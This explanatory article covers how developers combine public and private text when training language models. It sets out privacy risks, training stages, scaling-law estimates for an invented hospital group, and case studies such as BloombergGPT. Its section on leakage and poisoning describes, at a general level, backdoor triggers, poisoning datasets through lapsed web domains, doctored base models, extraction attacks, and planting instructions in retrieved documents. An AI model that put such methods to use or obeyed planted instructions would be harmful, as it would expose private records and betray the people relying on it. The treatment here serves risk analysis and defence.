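# Combining public and private training data in large language models: why it is done and what it risks

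## Public data, private data and the stages of training

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a unit of text that is, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word. Developers build a model by adjusting its weights (the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its predictions) until it predicts a large body of existing text well. Most of that text comes from the web. Hospitals, software companies and intelligence agencies also hold a lot of text that never appears on the web, such as patient notes, source code and classified reports, and many of them want a model that can use it.

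The owner of restricted text can train a model from scratch on that text alone. It can also take a base model, which has already been trained on broad and mostly public data, and train it further on the restricted text. A third option is retrieval, which keeps the restricted text out of training. When a user asks a question, software searches the owner's documents and places the relevant passages in the model's input. Most owners who want the text in the model start from a base model, because their own text is usually too little to train a capable one. This combines two bodies of text, with different authors and different permitted readers, in a single set of weights.

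### What "public" and "private" mean

Public data is text that anyone can obtain, mostly from the web. Private data is text whose owner restricts who may read it. Both definitions depend only on who can access the text, not on whether it is harmless or true, or who wrote it.

Regulators use similar but finer categories. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that place general-purpose models on the European market must publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the headings. A publicly available dataset is one that a third party compiled and that anyone can download free of charge, whole or in chunks. Text that a developer's own crawlers collect from websites has a separate heading, though it is just as public in the sense above. Developers obtain private datasets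 from third parties, either under a commercial licence or by other routes such as data intermediaries. Further headings cover data from the developer's own users, synthetic text from other models, and other data, including examples from hired labellers. The template classifies data by how the developer obtained it, and any mention of personal data would appear only in a free-text description.

Public text contains a lot of personal data. Researchers have trained many models on the Pile, an open corpus of 383 billion tokens drawn from 22 smaller collections. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran pattern-matching detectors over the whole corpus, checked a sample of the matches by hand, and scaled the totals by the share that proved genuine. They estimate that it contains 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 278,000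 phone numbers. The detectors had flagged nearly 1.3 million phone numbers, but the hand check showed that most were other strings of digits. The estimates count occurrences, so one address that appears on fifty pages counts fifty times.

The Pile includes some text that was once private. About half a million emails that circulated inside the American energy company Enron are now a public research corpus, and the Pile contains a processed copy of it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compares the public corpus with the Pile's copy and finds 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both.

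People often don't know that their text is in such a corpus. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) collect several cases, two of them from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 could complete one man's phone number because he had posted it years before, alongside technical documents, in a report to the government. Its training data also included a transcript of several thousand chat messages about sensitive political topics, and the participants probably did not know that anyone had recorded them. In another case, a programmer accidentally uploaded the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet to a public code repository, a coding assistant memorised it, and another user withdrew money from the account. This case rests on a press report, so it deserves less weight. Tramèr and colleagues object to privacy research that treats such text as free of risk.

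Cleaning removes some personal information from public data, but not all of it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web, whose curators had taken steps to protect privacy. They still found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show a résumé. They distinguish the data subject, whom a document describes, from the data uploader, who put it online, and note that the subject may not know about the upload. CommonPool is an image collection, so its numbers do not apply to text, but the distinction between subject and uploader does. Other curators clean more thoroughly. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a corpus of 154 billion tokens in which generic placeholders replace email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, card numbers and bank account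 numbers. A filter for those items would still miss a sentence about a named person's illness.

Anyone can write public text. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) use rough arithmetic to explain why developers accept this. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and a hundred million books at 100,000 words each would come to $10^{13}$. A billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about $10^{15}$ words in a decade, a hundred times as much as the books. In the training set of PaLM, a Google model from 2022, Wikipedia made up 4%, books 13%, web pages 27% and social media conversations 50%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe user-generated data as "both mostly unverified and potentially highly sensitive".

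Private text often includes writing from untrusted authors, because "private" describes who may read the text, not who can write it. A hospital restricts who may read its records, but the records include referral letters from outside clinics, messages from patients, and dictation that a contractor typed up. Support logs include messages from customers, and a company's private code repository may hold code that an employee copied from a public forum.

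### The stages of training

Text enters a model in stages, and different organisations often carry them out, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out. (Their work is a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute.)

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer feeds in text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

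$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The formula makes no distinction between a rule of grammar and a phone number. A badly predicted token raises the loss in either case, and training shifts the weights so as to predict it better. Memorisation, the storage of particular training text in the weights so that someone can reproduce or detect it, therefore arises from the same process that gives the model its general abilities. Public text dominates this stage, often with some licensed private collections mixed in.

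Continued pretraining trains a finished base model on a large body of specialised text, using the same loss as pretraining. Developers usually introduce bulk private data at this stage, such as a whole archive of notes or a whole code repository.

Fine-tuning comes later and uses far fewer examples. Many are pairs of a request and a good answer, which people write for the purpose. Developers may also ask people to compare several answers and then train the model to give the kind those people prefer. An owner's private data enters at this stage as worked examples of the task, such as ward notes paired with the discharge summary a doctor wrote from them.

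A developer can do either kind of later training with fewer computing resources by training an adapter, a small set of weights added to the base model, while leaving the original weights fixed. The most common method is LoRA. Whatever the training extracts from the private text goes into the adapter, which the owner can store as a separate small file. That file needs as much protection as a fully retrained model. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) catalogues poisoning attacks on adapter training alongside those on pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning.

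Retrieval does not change the weights, so it is not part of any of these stages. The European Commission likewise leaves retrieved documents out of the mandatory summary unless the model actively learns from them.

Because different organisations carry out the stages, whoever does the later training mostly has to take the earlier training on trust. The European summaries could help. A company that modifies a base model so heavily that it counts as the provider of a new one reports only the data it added and names the model it started from, so a reader can look up the base model's own summary. The Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce this reporting duty since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. However, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review by an Irish research group that month, found that most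 providers name Common Crawl, a periodically updated public archive of the web, without giving the version, and that no provider listed the websites it had crawled. Someone choosing a base model can learn little more from such summaries than that the model was trained on web text.

### Leakage and poisoning

Leakage is a failure of confidentiality in which information from the training data reaches someone who has no right to it. It includes extraction, in which someone recovers the training text by querying the model or reading its weights, and membership inference, in which someone works out whether a given record was in the training data. If the training data consists of psychiatric notes, even confirming that a person's record is in it discloses sensitive information about them. Leakage can also happen without an attacker, since a user who asks an innocent question may receive a stranger's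 details in the answer.

Poisoning is an integrity violation in which someone inserts or alters training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interference that makes a system fail at its intended purpose and produce what the attacker wants. They also list poisoning as a route to privacy compromise, since an attacker can poison a model to make it leak private information.

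How much harm an attacker can do depends on what the attacker can reach.

An attacker who can only publish web pages can still poison pretraining data if a crawler collects those pages. Vassilev and colleagues describe a more reliable method, which exploits datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Each user downloads the content afresh, so an attacker can buy a listed domain whose registration has lapsed and put new content at the old address. CommonPool is distributed this way, as a table of image links with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) for each image. Users who recompute the hashes can detect swapped files, but not content that was already malicious when the curators first collected it.

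Someone who uploads a base model has more control, because they set the weights directly and don't depend on a crawler finding their data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a pretrained model survived the user's own fine-tuning. People who contribute fine-tuning examples can affect fewer tokens, but the training set is also smaller, and developers often recruit many people to write or rate the examples.

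The remaining attackers act after training and mostly try to make the model leak data. Anyone with access to the finished model can send it queries, and they learn more if the service returns the probability of each token along with the text. Someone who can read the weights can compute those probabilities for any text, as often as they like, with no operator to notice unusual queries. If the model's owner relies on retrieval, another attacker can edit the documents that the software fetches to plant instructions in the model's input.

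### An illustrative hospital group

In this invented example, a hospital group holds 2 billion tokens of clinical notes, or about 5 million notes averaging 400 tokens each. The notes come from emergency medicine, cardiology, oncology and psychiatry. Staff may read their own department's notes but need a reason to open any others. The group wants a model that drafts discharge summaries and answers clinicians' questions, and it is considering a base model with 7 billion parameters (individual weights), downloadable from a model-sharing site.

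The group deliberately chose a model small enough to run on its own servers. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 14 gigabytes. Tramèr and colleagues warn that the most capable models are too large for most data owners to run, so using one means sending private data to an outside company, which is a loss of confidentiality even if the model memorises none of it.

| What the attacker can do | Who could do it in the invented example | Likely failure |
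|---|---|---|
| Publish web pages | Anyone whose page reached the base model's pretraining text, perhaps years earlier | Poisoning |
| Upload a base model | Whoever posted the model, or a doctored copy under a similar name | Poisoning, including changes that increase later leakage |
| Contribute training examples | A transcription contractor, a referring clinic, a patient whose message a nurse pastes into a note | Poisoning |
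| Query the finished model | A cardiology nurse curious about a colleague's psychiatric notes, or an intruder with a stolen login | Leakage |
| Read the weights | A systems administrator, or anyone at all if the group releases the model | Leakage |

If the group trained only on its own notes, it would not be exposed to the web page author or the base model's uploader, but it would still be exposed to the contractor, the nurse and the administrator. Retrieval would keep the notes out of the weights, so nobody could extract them from there, but the group would still need somebody else's model to process the retrieved passages, and the search software would have to enforce the departmental rules on every question. Adding the notes to the base model exposes the group to everyone in the table. The group is considering it anyway because its entire archive is about a two-hundredth the size of the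 Pile.

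## Why private data alone is rarely enough

The hospital group could leave out the Pile and train a model only on its own notes. It can estimate in advance how good that model would be by using scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers have fitted to measurements of how the loss falls as models grow and train on more text.

### The scaling formula

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They summarised the results as

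$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $L$ is the average loss per token. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, since nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from having limited text to train on. Because the terms add up, a shortage of text puts a floor under the loss, and making the model bigger doesn't remove it.

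Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it is best to increase both in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers at the time followed an earlier scaling law that favoured larger models, and they trained most large models on around 300 billion tokens regardless of size. Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters, so it was trained on only about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large exam-style test, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This is only one comparison at full scale, but Chinchilla also did better on nearly every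 other test they ran.

The rule of 20 has held up better than the constants in the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The 2022 constants fit the data badly because Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents too coarsely in print and their fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer (one of the lead authors later confirmed this). Even without the rounding, the 2022 fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected fit implies about 20, which matches how Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla.

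| Constants | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The constants still vary a little with the fitting method, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) shows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting a model's parameters and found that the main results don't depend on which one is used.

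Developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-token rule only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. The rule doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects millions of users will train a small model for much longer than the rule suggests, because each answer from a smaller model costs less to produce. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter.

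### Two billion tokens of notes

At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2 billion tokens in the illustrative hospital archive suit a model with 100 million parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model that the group has in mind calls for 140 billion tokens, 70 times what it has. Putting both cases into the formula gives these losses:

| Illustrative model | Training tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
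|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 2 billion | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 2.18 | 2.17 |

The correction hardly matters here. Because loss is logarithmic, the gap between 3.44 and 2.17 is bigger than it looks. The model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 3% at a loss of 3.44 and about 11% at 2.17.

If the group had computing power to spare, it could train the larger model on the notes it has, because the rule of 20 is only advice about spending money well. With the corrected constants, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 billion tokens would have a loss of 2.82, which is lower than the small model's. But the shortage of text accounts for 0.83 of that loss, and even a model with infinitely many parameters would only reach 2.64 with the same amount of text.

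The real result would probably be worse than 2.82, because this model would have 0.29 tokens per parameter and the formula is unreliable at ratios that low. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, the five runs with the lowest ratios, all under 0.4, had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar budgets. They left these runs out of their fit and say they don't know what went wrong.

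All of these numbers come from general text. Clinical notes are full of templates and stock abbreviations, which probably makes them easier to predict, so the group shouldn't expect a loss of exactly 3.44. A model may also need less text if the text is of higher quality. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a 2024 result in which higher-quality text lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio would have to fall about seventyfold for the notes to suit a 7-billion-parameter model.

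### Reading the notes more than once

The group could also train on the same notes several times. Hoffmann and colleagues never tested this, since none of their runs got through the available text even once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, did, with another 400 or so models of up to 9 billion parameters. They replace $D$ in the formula with an effective number of tokens,

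$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ is a constant that they estimate at about 15. When $R$ is small, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. As $R$ grows, the exponential vanishes and $D'$ approaches $U(1 + R^{*})$, or about 16 times the original text. For the illustrative archive, this gives:

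| Passes over the notes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| 4 | 8 billion | 7.4 billion |
| 16 | 32 billion | 21 billion |
| 100 | 200 billion | just under 32 billion |

The first few repetitions are almost as useful as new data. In one of the experiments, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion different tokens. After about 16 passes, further repetition adds little. The hospital's ceiling of 32 billion effective tokens is less than a quarter of the 140 billion that the larger model needs.

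Muennighoff and colleagues apply a similar discount to parameters, because a model much too big for its text wastes most of its size. They find that surplus parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens do, with a constant of about 5.3 instead of 15. The notes suit a model of 100 million parameters, so a larger model trained on them can have at most about 630 million effective parameters, whatever its real size. Putting both ceilings into the corrected formula gives a minimum loss of about 2.5 from the notes alone, however long the training. This estimate is rough because the two sets of constants come from different experiments. A loss of 2.5 would be a big improvement on 3.44, so the 2 billion tokens are useful, but it is still well above 2.17. Even getting close to 2.5 would take an enormous amount of computing.

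The formula also leaves out ways repetition can do harm. Some of the models trained for 44 passes got worse midway through, which the formula cannot represent. Models also memorise duplicated text more easily, which gives a hospital a particular reason not to train a model on the same psychiatric notes forty times.

Another remedy is to mix in text from elsewhere. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the training text with Python code, average performance on 19 natural-language tasks did not fall. They suggest doubling a scarce corpus with code and then training on the combined data four times, to get eight times as many useful tokens. The code comes from public repositories, so a hospital that did this would no longer be training on private data alone.

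A hospital's notes may also lack the information needed to answer a clinician's question, since doctors rarely write in them how a drug works or what a guideline recommends. The loss measures how well a model predicts more notes, so a model trained only on these notes could achieve a very low loss without having read an explanation of either.

### The shortage of verified text

If the group needs public text, it would presumably prefer text that somebody has checked, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that there isn't enough. They reason that models become more accurate with more data, so restricting them to quality datasets would greatly harm performance. This claim supports their larger argument that no model of this kind can be both highly accurate and secure.

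The word counts from El-Mhamdi and colleagues support their argument less firmly than their paper suggests. At 20 tokens per parameter, Wikipedia's 4 billion words are enough for a model with a little over 200 million parameters, which is certainly too small. But the world's books, at $10^{13}$ words, would be enough for a model with 500 billion parameters, so the argument depends on how many books one trusts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues trust few of them, because books contain propaganda, ethnic hatred and outdated medicine, such as the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which listed homosexuality as a mental illness for decades. If one book in a hundred could be trusted, those books would be enough for a model with about 5 billion parameters.

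Current practice makes the shortage more severe. At Qwen3's 4,500 tokens per parameter, every book ever written would be enough for a model with only about 2 billion parameters. (El-Mhamdi and colleagues also say that internet users write a million times as much in a decade as Wikipedia contains. By their own figures it is 250,000 times as much, which changes nothing important.)

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) ran a more practical test in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and code. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on 1 trillion and 2 trillion tokens of it. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, even though those models were trained on unlicensed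 web text. It was especially good at coding and academic knowledge but weaker on everyday common sense, perhaps because the corpus has few personal blogs or hobby sites. The 2-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta.

At that scale, giving up most of the web did no great harm. A shortage of data began to show in the larger run, where Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens. They think this held the model back. Qwen3 8B beat both Comma models on most benchmarks, but it had 18 to 36 times as much training text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the licences from that of the training budget.

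An open licence doesn't mean that anyone has verified the text. Kandpal and colleagues checked the copyright of each source by establishing who owned it, and rejected several where they doubted the licence. But the Common Pile includes question-and-answer forums, wikis, comments on code repositories and two decades of chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, all written by strangers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues could therefore accept every result from the Comma models and still argue that nobody has trained a comparable model on verified text. The results do, however, undermine the idea that a developer needs to take the whole web indiscriminately.

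### BloombergGPT

The financial data company Bloomberg has far more text than a hospital group, but it still chose not to rely on its own text alone. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model for which the researchers gathered 363 billion tokens of financial text from the company's archives and 345 billion tokens of general public text. They trained the model on 569 billion tokens of this mixture. They wanted it to lead on financial tasks without falling behind on others.

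Even the financial half was mostly public. Of its 363 billion tokens, 298 billion came from Bloomberg's crawl of financially relevant websites, and 14 billion came from company filings, which anyone can read. The news and other documents that Bloomberg wrote itself, over about fifteen years, came to only 5 billion tokens, or 0.7% of the two halves combined. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 250 million parameters, 1/200 the size of the one Bloomberg built.

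BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than the general models that Wu and colleagues compared it with. Its lead didn't last long. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested OpenAI's general models on several of the same tasks. They also listed the best small models that other researchers had trained for each task. The scores are percentages, and higher is better:

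| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names of people, places and organisations | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

BloombergGPT scored well above OPT, a general model of similar size, which suggests that the financial text did help. OPT has 66 billion parameters and scored only 51.6 on the sentiment task and 27.9 on the questions. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT because it was larger, but they couldn't check because OpenAI had not disclosed its size. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of these public test questions in training, either. Li and colleagues also had no access to the internal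 tasks that Bloomberg cared about most. For an organisation deciding whether to build its own model, though, the reason GPT-4 did better matters less than how soon it did. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper from a rival project, puts the cost of training BloombergGPT at about $2.67 million, and within months a general model that anyone could rent was better at most of the shared tasks.

### Where specialised data is enough

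The last column of the table is an exception. The small models, each trained for a single task, beat both large ones at classifying headlines and finding names. The name-finder was a conditional random field, a statistical method much older than large language models. It scored 82.7 when trained on financial agreements like those in the test, but only 17.2 when trained on general text. A data owner with a narrow task and a few thousand labelled examples of it may well not need a large language model, provided that the documents don't change much.

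Results in medicine are similar. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compares specialised clinical models with 345 million parameters to much larger general models given only instructions and examples in the prompt. The clinical models did substantially better on tasks such as extracting information from notes, even when fine-tuned on few labelled examples.

General models have improved a great deal since. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), general models tended to beat medical ones, particularly at answering questions. This is a single benchmark of small models, and it doesn't show which kind would be better at reading one hospital's own shorthand. The same paper warns that a general model might treat "abdominal pain with guarding" (a sign of a possible emergency) much like unspecified abdominal pain. Specialised training may help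 most with extracting facts from clinical notes, and general training with answering questions, which would explain the two studies' different results. But the studies used different models two years apart, so they can't confirm this.

The most impressive models trained on private data alone are the Comet models, which use coded medical records instead of prose. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, most of whom work at the medical records software company Epic, describe them in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025). The models started from random weights and learned only from the de-identified records of 118 million patients. Each record is a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a prescription, a laboratory result or the passage of time, and the model learns to predict the next one. To estimate a patient's risk, the software has the model generate many possible futures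 and counts how often the outcome occurs.

Waxler and colleagues tested Comet on 78 tasks against specialised models they had trained separately for each task. The largest Comet, with 1 billion parameters, matched or beat the specialised models on most tasks. For predicting readmission to hospital within 30 days, it scored 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.717 for the best specialised model. It did worse than the specialised models at predicting later diagnoses for patients with high cholesterol, and Waxler and colleagues don't know why. They did not compare Comet with a general language model.

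Scale is a large part of the explanation. The records came from 310 health systems and amounted to 151 billion tokens, about 75 times the illustrative hospital archive. The models also needed much more data for their size than text models do, and the best ratio was about 1,000 tokens per parameter. The largest model was trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, or roughly a dozen passes through the records. But its language was much easier to learn. A diagnosis code has one spelling and no grammar, so a model that only has to produce such codes does not need the web's examples of how people write.

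The illustrative hospital group could train a small model to find drug names in its notes, and if it joined a pool like Epic's, it might get good predictions of readmission. Without the pool, 2 billion tokens of coded events would suit a model with 2 million parameters, at Comet's ratio of tokens to parameters. But the group wants a model that can draft discharge summaries and answer clinicians' questions in sentences. Neither kind of model could do that, so the group still needs a base model that learned to write from other people's text.

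## How developers combine the two kinds of data

The hospital group can add its notes to somebody else's model at several points in training. It could mix them into pretraining, continue the pretraining of a finished base model, fine-tune all the weights on worked examples, or train an adapter and leave the original weights unchanged. The choice affects the cost, what the model learns, and how much work it takes to remove a record if a patient later asks.

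### Where private data can enter

Training runs take roughly $6ND$ operations each, and the amount of compute differs widely between them. Suppose the illustrative 7-billion-parameter base model was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, like the larger Comma run. Continuing for another 20 billion tokens would take a hundredth as much compute. Fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs of ward notes and discharge summaries, at 2,000 tokens a pair, would take a thousandth as much compute per pass as the 20-billion-token run.

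| Point of entry | Private text needed | Operations in the illustrative case | What the model gains | Removing the text later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Hundreds of millions of tokens | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | The most, where the text is unlike the web | Pretrain again without it |
| Continued pretraining | Tens of millions of tokens or more | $8.4 \times 10^{20}$ | Vocabulary, style and facts, at some risk to general ability | Go back to the base model and repeat the run |
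| Full fine-tuning | Thousands of worked examples | $8.4 \times 10^{17}$ per pass | Mainly how to do a particular task | Go back to the earlier weights and repeat the run |
| Adapter | Thousands of worked examples | Somewhat fewer, with much less memory | Usually less than full fine-tuning | Delete the adapter and train another |

The amounts of text are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the categories overlap. For instance, a developer can train an adapter on bulk text.

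LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so that the model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the two thin matrices, together called an adapter, hold 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. Training changes only those numbers, which limits what the adapter can learn. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) used full fine-tuning in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* because earlier research had found that adapters usually ended with a worse loss. Amazon Web Services (AWS) likewise advises customers that models absorb more domain knowledge through full fine-tuning.

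Removing a patient's record from a model is difficult at every stage of training. Each training step shifts many weights slightly, and later steps shift the same weights again, so nobody can find the record in the weights and delete it. The dependable method is to return to a copy of the weights from before the record was used, then repeat all the later training without it. An adapter makes it easy to return to the earlier weights, since they never changed. But deleting the adapter also removes what it learned from every other patient, and the group would have to train a new one to get that back.

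### Catastrophic forgetting

If a training run uses only clinical notes, its loss measures only how well the model predicts clinical notes. An adjustment that slightly improves those predictions lowers the loss, so training will make that adjustment even if it ruins the model's ability to do algebra. This decline in earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

A small private dataset causes a second problem, overfitting. The model continues to get better at predicting the notes in its training set, but its predictions for other notes from the same hospital improve at first and then get worse. Developers therefore keep some notes out of the training set and stop training when the loss on those notes is lowest.

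Bethune and colleagues, who work at Apple, measured both effects in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They used five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters, twelve kinds of text from the Pile, and between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each kind. They stopped at the lowest held-out loss on the new text, then checked how far the loss on general web text had risen. This formula predicted the result with an average error of about half a percent:

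$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$D$ is the number of tokens of new text, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $p$ is the share of general text the developer mixes in. $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that vary with the kind of text. Forgetting grows with $D$ because a larger dataset takes longer to learn, so the weights drift further. It shrinks with $N$ because a larger model has more room for both kinds of text. $B$ is in the hundreds or thousands, so even a tiny $p$ affects forgetting.

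The Enron emails were among the twelve kinds of text. Putting their constants into the formula, with 30 million tokens of email, gives these increases in the general loss:

| Model | No general text | 1% general text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | about 0.47 | about 0.17 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | about 0.14 | about 0.07 |

The constant $E$ accounts for about 0.05 of every entry, and no amount of mixing removes it. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), which was higher in their fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining. Excluding this constant, mixing in 1% general text removed nearly three-quarters of the damage.

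They recommend 1% as a rule of thumb. The hospital group shouldn't rely on it for a long training run, because its archive has more than sixty times as many tokens as the largest dataset they tried, and its base model is over five times the size of their largest.

### Mixing private and general text

Mixing changes what the training run tries to minimise. With a private share $w$, the loss becomes

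$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = w\,L_{\text{private}}(\theta) + (1 - w)\,L_{\text{general}}(\theta).$$

Software draws each training example from the private data with probability $w$ and from the general data otherwise. (The $p$ in the Apple formula is $1 - w$.) When an adjustment to the model would improve its loss on the private data but worsen its loss on the general data, $w$ determines how much each change counts. At $w = 1$, the general loss is ignored. At $w = 0.75$, an adjustment that improves the private loss by 0.01 lowers the combined loss only if it worsens the general loss by less than 0.03. The value of $w$ also determines how many times a training run of a given length goes through the private data.

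General text takes up training steps that could otherwise go to the private task, but in the Apple experiments, small amounts of it barely changed the loss on the new text. When the new text was scarce, adding general text sometimes lowered that loss.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found a clearer benefit. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens in all, including 4 million tokens of specialised text. To do as well as fine-tuning with general text mixed in, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much specialised text for instruction-following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code. In Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, mixing in general text raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

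These findings are more consistent with the Apple results than they appear, because loss falls very slowly as data grows. By the Apple constants for the Enron emails, doubling the emails lowers the loss on them by only about 3%, so a method that helps as much as nearly doubling the data may barely change the loss.

A hospital that downloads a base model usually can't get the model's original training text, so it has to find a substitute. Kotha and Liang had the same problem with Llama and used public text collections they judged to be similar. Bethune and colleagues needed only about 600,000 tokens of general text in one run, but variety mattered, because the model began to overfit the general text too when they restricted the supply and repeated the same passages.

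### Amazon's test of a 75/25 mix

Amazon sells data mixing as part of a service called Nova Forge. AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (March 2026) reports a test of the service, so the numbers are the vendor's own.

The task was to sort customers' comments about a product, apparently a home camera, into a four-level hierarchy with 1,420 categories at the lowest level, such as night vision and completed returns. The team used 14,511 comments for training and 861 for testing. They fine-tuned all the weights of Nova 2 Lite, an Amazon model, and compared it with Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. They scored the sorting by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that the model found. To measure general ability, they used MMLU, the exam-style test on which Chinchilla beat Gopher.

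| Model | Training data | Sorting comments (F1) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | None (original model) | 0.387 | 0.75 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Customer data only | 0.554 | 0.47 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 75% customer data, 25% Amazon's data | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | None (original model) | 0.394 | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B | Customer data only | 0.555 | 0.0038 |

Training on customer data alone raised the model's sorting score by 17 points but lowered its general knowledge score by 28. With mixed data, the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge and about two-thirds of the sorting improvement. AWS opens its post by advertising 17% gains in F1 along with general scores close to the original, but no single model in the table achieved both. The 17-point gain came from the run without mixing, while the mixed run gained 12 points by AWS's rounding, or about 11 from the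 unrounded starting score.

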